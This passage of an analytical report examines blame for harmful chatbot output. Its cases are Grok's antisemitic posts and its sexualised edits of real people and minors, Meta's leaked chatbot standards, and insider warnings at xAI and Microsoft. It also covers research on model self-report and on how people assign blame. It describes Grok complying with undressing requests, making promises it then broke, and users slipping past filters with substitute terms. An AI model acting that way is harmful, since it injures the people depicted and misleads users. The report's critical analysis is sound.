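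The timing also casts doubt on xAI's explanation. Mowshowitz reports that after the weekend's update, but apparently before the worst posts, Grok was already telling users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and that critics saw their influence as subversive. If those answers came before the evening of 7 July, the discarded instructions can't have caused them. A user whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X and search results. 80,000 Hours adds that there was "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a new reasoning model over the weekend. If so, xAI had changed the model as well as its instructions.

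xAI made several changes that could each have helped Grok recover, so the recovery doesn't show which ones did. It removed the old instructions, deleted the "politically incorrect" line, "refactored the entire system" and said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted. It also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

### Whether another model would have done the same

Two commentators doubted at the time that a line in the system prompt could have had such a large effect. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like it. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation. Neither tested this, and both were discussing the line that people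 had seen xAI delete, since the company had not yet named the other three lines.

The closest thing to a test is Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, in which the words about not being afraid to offend triggered misbehaviour in a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code but not in the ordinary model. They used only one of xAI's three lines and asked their own test questions, without the hostile threads that Grok was answering. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared the full published Grok 4 prompt with a copy rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview, to see whether an audit could detect the bias. It did not try the July instructions. No one seems to have published a test that gives several models all three lines and a few of the original threads, though anyone with access to the models could run one.

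This evidence suggests that the instructions triggered the posts, but only because the model was already disposed to respond that way. That disposition seems avoidable, since GPT-4.1 lacked it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because language models are first trained on unfiltered online data (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Such training may explain where Grok learned the language, but not why Grok used it when rival chatbots, which also train on a great deal of web text, did not. ADL later compared how six models responded to antisemitic and extremist material and ranked Grok last, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL said Elon Musk was the Henry Ford*. The ranking is consistent with a lasting difference in training, though such a test also measures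 the effect of each model's instructions.

xAI both trained the model and wrote the instructions, so the division between them hardly affects its share of the responsibility. It does affect the remedy, because a company that only deletes three lines will keep a model that the next careless line can set off.

Musk also blamed users. He called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and, in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, described "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok". This is partly fair for the posts about Stancil, because users plainly asked for them and are responsible for asking. It's a poor excuse for the rest, because some of the Nazi references were unrequested and the developer sets how readily a chatbot complies.

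### The dates of Grok's image features

The changes to Grok's image tools are easier to follow, because the Privacy Commissioner of Canada obtained dates from the two companies.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok on X generates images with another company's model |
| December 2024 | xAI's own model, Aurora, takes over |
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account generates images in public threads, then edits them |
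| July 2025 | Grok Imagine replaces Aurora and preserves faces better |
| 23–24 December 2025 | X adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks sexualised images of identifiable people on @Grok, and limits the account's image generation to paying users |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI extends the block to Grok on X and to the separate app and website |

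404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would publicly undress people in images on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). This was two months before Grok Imagine launched and seven months before the button appeared. Requests multiplied during December, and according to Futurism (2026) the trend took off between the 28th and the 31st.

The button can't have been the direct source of the images @Grok posted, although the dates suggest a connection. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, where the result stayed private unless the user posted it. Most of the images that alarmed people came from @Grok, which had been editing pictures in public threads since the spring. The button may have contributed to the rise in these images by putting an editing tool beside every picture on X, which would have shown many people what Grok could do. The size of the rise is unknown because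 the published counts start on 25 December or later, so none of them cover the period before the button.

### AI Forensics' two measurements

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, took samples before and after the January restrictions. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the first. On 2 January Bouchaud collected, without selecting for content, about 20,000 images that @Grok had made since 25 December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It labelled 53% of the images as showing minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women.

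Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to support the claim that roughly half the images qualified. Like CCDH's definition of a sexualised image, the category is broad and doesn't measure consent. The requests give some evidence about consent, since 97.5% of the replies that mentioned @Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the author of the original post. The age estimates are less reliable because a program made them from faces. It estimated that 2% of the images showed someone 18 or younger, and Bouchaud looked through those and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

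By 13–14 January the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The brief doesn't give the size of this second sample. A small sample or an imperfect classifier might shift the figure by several points, but is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 40 points.

A drop in the share of images still has two possible causes. Let *s* be the share of image requests that ask for minimal attire, *c* the share of those that Grok fulfils, and *d* the share of all other requests that it fulfils. Then:

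share of images in minimal attire = s × c ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose that in December Grok fulfilled every request, so *c* and *d* were both 1 and *s* was 0.53. For the share of images to drop to 10%, either *c* would have to fall to about 0.1 while people kept asking for the same things, or *s* would have to fall to 0.1 while Grok kept fulfilling every request. The images would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a count of the refused requests.

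Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all after X limited image generation to subscribers. This change in users could explain the whole drop only if the rate in December had been 10% for verified users and 65% for everyone else, which would give 53% overall. AI Forensics doesn't report the two groups separately, but a gap that wide seems unlikely. Users may also have held back out of fear. Musk had threatened them with consequences on 3 January, X was suspending accounts, and several governments had opened investigations by the 14th. X was also deleting images, which could make a later sample look cleaner than what Grok had produced.

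The best evidence that the restrictions themselves worked is that the output changed only where they applied. On the morning of 9 January, NBC News (2026) found that @Grok had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people, but the Grok tab on X and the separate app still put people into swimwear and underwear on request, without a paid account. xAI had so far changed the rules only for the @Grok account. If it had quietly replaced the model everywhere, all three would have been affected.

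Nothing in the timeline suggests that Grok gained a new ability in the last week of December, so the rise that month came mostly from a change in what people asked for, and perhaps partly from the button. Those requests did harm because Grok fulfilled them. Most of this output had stopped on @Grok by the morning after xAI introduced its block in January, which makes it hard to argue that the earlier output was unavoidable. X and xAI said they had begun working on the problem on 28 December, so the block took them more than ten days, a delay the Commissioner criticised.

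### Whether users evaded the safeguards

xAI and X gave the Commissioner another account of December. They said that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards by using innocent-sounding words in place of explicit ones. There is some support for this. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Lefkowitz (2026) of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms of this kind, and 404 Media reported in January on a Telegram channel whose members kept finding new ways past Grok's limits.

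AI Forensics disagrees, saying that users needed only "simple and straightforward" requests. *Grok'd*, a report by the British nonprofit Centre for Information Resilience, supports this. It found that more than half of the requests the nonprofit collected contained similar or repeated wording that had no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, or between two and three images each on average, which looks more like a crowd copying one another than a small group of skilled attackers. Some people surely did evade the filters, but a phrase that gets through thousands of times is hardly evidence of clever evasion, and blocking a substitute term is routine once it has gone viral.

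### After the restrictions

Grok kept producing sexualised images of people after the restrictions. AI Forensics could still get them on 20 January, and the chatbot complied with most of Reuters' requests in private chats later that month. Fontana and colleagues' 3% rate for public image conversations covers only the period after the restrictions. They found confirmed cases throughout their five weeks of data, and on one day these made up slightly more than 6% of the conversations. They can't say whether the rate had fallen because they have no comparable sample from December. They had asked X for data in late 2025 under the EU law that gives researchers access, but X refused.

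In March, X told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. AI Forensics' figures imply a much larger drop, of about 96% in @Grok images showing minimal attire, assuming that verified users made as many images as before and that one in ten of those showed minimal attire. X may have counted something narrower or covered a different period. The Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved, and xAI gave no figures for its app and website. Both companies have since promised the Commissioner quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work.

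## Company documents, insiders and the model's own statements

The January restrictions showed that xAI could stop most of @Grok's sexualised images, but only documents and people who worked there can establish what the company had known, permitted or wanted while Grok was making them. Chockler and Halpern define blame by what an agent believed before acting, so a dated internal warning can matter more than a long series of tests. But a document alone can't show that a permission changed what a model produced.

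### Meta's chatbot standards

The most detailed internal rules to become public are Meta's. In August 2025 Reuters described a document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved example, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

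They also banned hate speech, with an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. This allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It was also allowed to write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. It could generate a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not of him using it on her. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, the chatbot could respond with one of her holding an enormous fish.

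Somebody at Meta had evidently considered such requests individually, since the rules specified which stage of a chainsaw attack to draw. No property of a model explains a rule like that. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone said the real policies prohibited such conversations, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

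Someone who approves 200 pages may not have read every example, so they could have approved the examples by mistake. This seems less likely for the rule, because its writers had considered children closely enough to set a separate limit at 13. The Decoder (2025) reports that another Meta spokesperson later conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

The standards don't fully explain what the chatbots did. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, including graphic descriptions of young children's bodies. The standards appear to prohibit the worst of this, so the permission to be "sensual" can't be the whole cause. Poor training or missing filters could explain the rest. The standards probably affect the models,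 since contractors reportedly use a revised version to train them, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

### Warnings inside Meta

A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made more of Meta's records public in January 2026, including messages from early 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults have romantic chatbots that played minors was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors". In March 2024 an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

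This is very strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because the people whose job was to predict it did so in writing, and the harm resembled what they had described. Meta also had outside warnings. Senator Markey reminded the company in a later letter that he had written in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for young people.

The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker. Reuters notes that none of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by him, so his views come from other people's accounts. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults. But according to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and romance between adults and chatbots that played minors. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking", which is a fair complaint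 about almost any filing, since each side chooses what helps its case, but Meta could address it by publishing the remaining documents.

Leaks also distort comparisons between companies. Nobody has published an equivalent 200 pages from most of Meta's competitors, whose rules might be stricter, looser or unwritten. Companies that write down their rules and warnings also give critics more to quote than companies that never discuss the subject.

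### What xAI permitted and prohibited

xAI publishes instructions for Grok on a public website for computer code. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes a version from 6 November 2025. Besides the line about "teenage" and "girl" that Salvaggio criticised, it told Grok to assume good intent and not to enforce additional content policies. There were to be "no restrictions" on fictional adult content with dark or violent themes. Another instruction told Grok not to create child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions.

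Read literally, the quoted lines don't permit Grok to undress a real woman, because a photograph of her is not fiction, but they don't forbid it either. A model told to assume good intent and add no rules might well treat an unmentioned case as allowed, but the complaint describes no test of this. Testing it would mean running the same requests with and without each line, as xAI did after the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

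Published instructions may also differ from the ones in use. xAI blamed those posts on a line about not being afraid to offend people, but Willison noticed that the line never appeared in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand. The November text is therefore only fair evidence of what Grok received in December, though it is good evidence of what xAI was willing to publish.

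The marketing is clearer evidence of what xAI wanted. When the company announced the first Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected. The complaint also quotes a since-deleted July 2025 post in which an employee advertised that the video tool's "spicy mode" could "do nudity". In August Musk defended the mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes. The plaintiffs take this as a reference to the wider availability of pornography on VHS, which is the obvious reading. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quotes xAI's description of the mode as a way to tell "edgier" and "more visually daring narratives".

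So xAI chose to offer sexual content and expected it to attract users. That doesn't show that the company wanted sexual images of people who had not agreed to them. Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". But xAI sold this permitted content alongside a tool for editing photographs, so it needed a safeguard to stop users from making sexual images of real people.

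SpaceX's 2026 *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its sale of shares to the public, warns investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Gizmodo had reported the same passage from the company's first public filing in May.

Lawyers write such passages broadly because investors can sue over a risk the company failed to disclose. The filing also came months after the scandal, so it can't prove that anybody foresaw the scandal. It is better evidence about the period afterwards, when the company still offered modes it had described as riskier than its standard products. Elsewhere the filing refers to regulators' questions about "misuse" of Grok, which puts the emphasis back on users. Both descriptions can be true, since a feature can make misuse easier.

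xAI's prohibitions look strict by comparison. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), dated May, bans publishing, sharing or distributing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and expressly includes generated ones. The quoted ban covers what people do with an image, though, and doesn't mention generating it. X's safety team went further in April and said that it prohibited users from generating such images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* relays what WIRED found some weeks later: dozens of sexualised fakes of well-known women among hundreds of public links on Grok's website. They disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

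A rule for users has no effect on a model unless the developer also builds it into the training, instructions or filters. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company trained one version to refuse requests, first with worked examples of reasoning about the refusal policy and then with practice on both harmless and harmful requests. The model was meant to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law", without refusing too many sensitive ones. Legality is a different standard from consent, so where the law doesn't forbid making a degrading picture of a colleague, a model trained this way could comply even after the user has said that the colleague objects. Grok complied with such requests in Reuters' tests in January, but those tests used an earlier version, so the model card can't directly explain the results.

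### Accounts from inside xAI

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post, is the fullest account of how Grok's treatment of sexual content changed. It draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. In spring 2025 xAI asked the staff who label training material to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent content. Musk was pressing for a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. One of Grok's companion characters had instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration".

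Three people said xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so as not to teach the chatbot to produce it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025, and a worker on the image generator recalled being told that labelling AI nudes was fine. If they are right, xAI understood how its labelling could affect the model and then dropped the precaution.

Reviewing explicit material doesn't prove that a company wants to generate it, because the company may need labelled examples to train a filter, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. In this case, though, a manager described the purpose as training Grok to take part in sexual conversations, which counts against that explanation.

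The worker on the image generator also recalled frequent requests to undress people from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it is in the same range as the 82% compliance rate that Reuters' reporters found in mid-January 2026 using different requests.

According to two of the sources, X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at rival companies. X usually finds child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that would not automatically recognise a newly edited photograph. Musk and the two companies did not answer the Post's detailed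 questions. The reporters obtained the waiver and verified the companion's instructions themselves, but the account of the warnings relies on the sources' memory unless a court obtains the messages.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image tool

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, spent three months trying to raise concerns about Copilot Designer, an image generator that Microsoft had built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In March 2024 he wrote under his own name to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his main example, that the tool would sometimes add a sexually objectified image of a woman when given only the words "car accident".

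Jones gave no failure rate, but anyone could repeat the request, so his claim required less trust than most insiders' claims do. According to his letters, Microsoft first advised him to report his findings to OpenAI, which he did. After he published an open letter to OpenAI in December 2023, Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. Quartz points out that OpenAI had already acknowledged, in its October 2023 system card for DALL-E 3, that the model tended to sexualise women. By the time Jones wrote to the regulator, neither company could plausibly have called the problem unforeseeable.

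Jones thought that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT users did not get the same harmful images because OpenAI had put different safeguards around the model there. If he was right, the model itself tended to produce such images, but the harm to Copilot's users was still avoidable. OpenAI and Microsoft would then share responsibility for that harm, OpenAI for supplying a model with a known fault and Microsoft for selling it with weaker protection than OpenAI used itself.

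Microsoft responded by blocking the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), along with requests for images of children with assault rifles. The tool also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It still produced violent car crash scenes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). This is to be expected, because a list of blocked phrases can't catch something the user never requested. Microsoft attributed the changes to its continuous monitoring, according to GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot*, but they came within days after the letters.

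### Grok's "apology"

In late December 2025 Grok's account on X posted that it deeply regretted making a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. The post called this "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". A user had asked Grok to write the post, as *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* explains, though many readers took it for a statement by the company. The article found no acknowledgement from xAI, X or Musk.

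The confusion between Grok's statements and xAI's spread quickly. CBS News described Grok's posts as an admission, while xAI's own reply to CBS was "Legacy Media Lies". A spokesman for RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, criticised xAI for calling the cases "isolated", though the word came from Grok. The class action complaint also cites Grok's posts as acknowledgements.

X's actual position was nearly the opposite of the apology. On 3 January its safety account blamed the users who had prompted Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports. The complaint contains better evidence of what the company knew. A member of xAI's technical staff replied on 1 January to a user who had raised the problem, and had presumably read the user's message.

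Grok's promises were no more reliable than its confession. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI, told PBS that Grok made more images of her after its replies confirmed that she did not consent and included a promise to stop. A promise in one conversation doesn't change the model's parameters or the filters around it, so the next user gets the same system.

### Whether a chatbot can testify about its maker

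Liability for defamation in American law can depend on the speaker's state of mind. In his lawsuit against Google, Robby Starbuck argues that accusations Google's chatbot made against the company help to show the company's state of mind. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory of proving fault.

Starbuck argues that the chatbot invents damaging claims, yet he also asks a court to believe its damaging claims about Google. The two positions are compatible, because an unreliable source can be right about some things, but the second needs a reason to think the chatbot is better informed about Google than about Starbuck.

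Research on self-report gives reason to believe only a narrow class of statements that models make about themselves. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing it. The models could often describe the behaviour anyway. For example, a model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Models could sometimes also correctly report that they had a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, though by default they could not name the trigger. A model's description of its own behaviour can therefore provide some information about its training.

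*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025, Anthropic) tested whether models can notice their own internal states. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting, and almost never reported one when he had added nothing. If false reports occur 1% of the time, a positive report is 20 times as likely when a concept has been added as when none has. Silence would be only weak evidence that nothing was added, because the model would stay silent 80% of the time with an added concept and 99% of the time without one.

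Neither ability covers what Grok said about December or what Google's chatbot said about Google.

| Statement | How the model could know | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I tend to write insecure code" | Training may leave it able to describe its habits | Many test requests |
| "I made this image on 28 December" | From the thread or a web search | The image and the company's logs |
| "xAI is reviewing this" | Only if someone published it or told the model | A statement by xAI |
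| "My maker did this knowingly" | Only from its training text, its instructions or a search | Emails, complaints and test results |

A chatbot has no memory of meetings at the company that trained it. It does have the user's side of the conversation, and someone who complains of being defamed and asks who is to blame has supplied most of the answer. How much the answer is worth depends on a ratio:

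strength of the evidence = P(accusation if the company knew) ÷ P(accusation if it did not)

The bottom half of the ratio is easy to estimate. A tester could bring the chatbot newly invented grievances, which Google can't have known about, and count how often it accuses Google of acting knowingly. Suppose it did so in 58% of conversations. Even if it always made the accusation when Google really knew, the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.7, which should hardly change a careful juror's view. If it almost never accused Google over invented grievances, the accusation in Starbuck's case would deserve an explanation, and Google's own records would be the place to look for it.

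## Whom people blame

Few jurors, voters or newspaper readers will ever calculate such a ratio, but how they divide blame affects verdicts, public pressure on companies and what a company expects a failure to cost. Researchers usually study this by describing an incident to people online and asking who is at fault. Few of these studies concern generated sexual images, violent content or defamation, so most of the evidence concerns incidents such as hacking, biased hiring and bad advice.

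### Requested and unrequested harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user tells the system to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the system picks the method. Some versions also mention a developer who either ignored worrying test results or failed to test the system properly. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, and roughly 55 to 80 people read each version.

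| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests hacking, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| User requests hacking, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User requests money, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| User requests money, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the user much more for requested harm than for unrequested harm, but they blamed the developer heavily in both cases. If people judge images the same way, they would blame someone who asks Grok to undress a neighbour the most, and xAI only slightly less. Hacking a bank is a weak comparison, though, because the victims lose money rather than privacy.

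Participants blamed the developer who ignored the test results about as much as the one who tested too little. They apparently thought that the developer who tested too little should have found the danger. The user's request also differed between the two stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

The user's blame also depended on who else was in the story. For the innocent request, it fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a negligent developer, even though this version also said the user had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. It fell to 28 when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's request was the same in all three versions, and participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

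People who think an AI system behaved badly may still blame the person using it. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often criticised the user for not ending the conversation or switching to another model. Others held the programmer responsible for anything the system did.

### Seeing a mind in the system

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI system more, and the humans behind it less, when they think it has a mind. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. They also rated the AI's ability to plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about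 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 percentage points less for the company.

That study could not show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the shift, so Joo ran two experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that distributed vaccines unfairly or censored important news. Half the descriptions gave the AI a name, a height and hobbies. On a seven-point scale of fault, the human-like description raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, but chance could explain that difference.

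The other experiment had 101 participants and concerned an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called the AI Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. Tony received 10%, compared with 6% for the unnamed AI, and the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. Both effects were fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and statistically significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction.

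The evidence that a human-like system attracts blame is stronger than the evidence that it reduces blame for the company. The company's share fell only when participants had to divide 100% of the blame, which meant that any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Even then, participants blamed the company more than twice as much as Tony.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) likewise found that blame for a machine doesn't simply replace blame for people. In three studies of harmful decisions by AI systems, the 1,153 participants put a lot of blame on both developers and users. When a system's explanation showed that it had decided by race or gender, they blamed the developer and user more, but not the machine. How much they blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming machines made sense. A company that calls its chatbot responsible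 may persuade people who already think machines can be blamed, but probably few others.

### Where the AI's share goes

American courts cannot make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who would have blamed the system must assign that blame to others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* measured how 199 American mock jurors reassigned it. Each juror judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the AI, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not legally be at fault.

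About 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way at first, but differently by the end.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
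| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should answer for its system, the first juror's division is the right one. The researchers call any departure in favour of the company "blame leakage":

leakage = increase in the victim's share + increase in the user's share

This gives 0 points for the first juror, 8 for the second and 25 for the third. The second juror only scaled up the remaining shares to fill the gap, as courts often do when one party can't pay. The third reduced the company's share. If damages were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share of fault, the victim could recover $90,000 under the first division but only $75,000 under the third.

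In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants shifted some blame to the victim, the user or both. After allowing for proportional scaling, the figure was 27%. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group answered the question twice without the new instruction. The shift also isn't always a mistake, because in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases the researchers had written the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

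The jurors rarely adjusted their findings to change who would pay. Some learned of rules under which compensation changes sharply when fault crosses a threshold, and a calculator showed them the result. Only 10 of their 258 judgments then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned other rules. One juror did cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the victim's right to compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

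### Algorithms, motives and credit

People may be less angry at a company when software causes the harm. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) compared gender discrimination in hiring by an algorithm with the same discrimination by a person. The blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms* describes eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, and less likely to find the company legally liable.

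The explanation in the manuscript version of the paper is that machines seem to lack any motive to be prejudiced. This fits the group's finding that outrage was greater when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found, in four studies with 1,252 participants, that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. That result comes from a conference poster, so it deserves less weight. Still, Bigman worked on both, and the disagreement makes it risky to assume that people will be lenient with a company whenever its software discriminates, let alone when it produces a sexual image.

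Using a text generator probably does little to protect the user from blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people need effort or talent to earn credit for good work but can be blamed for harm if they were merely careless. Someone who lets a chatbot write an article may therefore deserve little praise if it is good but full blame if it defames somebody. Their argument is philosophical, but in a later test of the idea, British participants blamed people more for harmful text written with a language model than for harmful text written without one. This result fits X's view that users remain responsible.

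### Whether human-like wording matters

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early vaccine doses to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", as Joo recounts. Headlines can also shift attention to the software. A report that Grok "apologised" makes the chatbot sound like the wrongdoer, even though a user had requested the apology. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to an AI "agent", but adds that controlled research is still needed to show how much such framing matters.

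*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes whom people hold responsible for harm. The researchers wrote two versions of articles explaining language models or recommendation systems. One version used human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other used plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The plainer version also sometimes named the people in charge, for example by describing companies as using a recommendation system to influence shoppers, rather than the system as influencing them by itself. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies.

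Across the 718 people who read these articles, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the developer, the user or the AI. For just the articles about language models, the evidence favoured no effect for the developer but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

The experiment is weaker evidence about blame than it first appears. To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. Beliefs about responsibility may be hard to change in one sitting, whatever the wording. The study's articles also explained technology in general rather than reporting a particular failure. A more direct test would give people two reports of the same harmful image,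 one saying that the chatbot apologised and the other that the company's software generated an apology on request, and then ask how much they blame the company.

Joo's descriptions had a stronger effect on how much people blamed the AI, perhaps because people read that the specific system that did the harm had hobbies or could make intentional decisions. A human-sounding verb in an article implies much less. If the difference is real, a company's decision to give its chatbot a name and a personality may affect blame more than a journalist's choice of verb does.

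### What polls ask

Polls show strong opposition to fake sexual images. Futurism's *We All Hate This* reports a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons said AI systems like Grok should not be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults. Fontana and colleagues cite research that also found strong opposition, especially to images of sexual acts, though attitudes varied with gender and the person's relationship to the creator. Such answers put pressure on companies and lawmakers, but they don't show how people would divide the blame.

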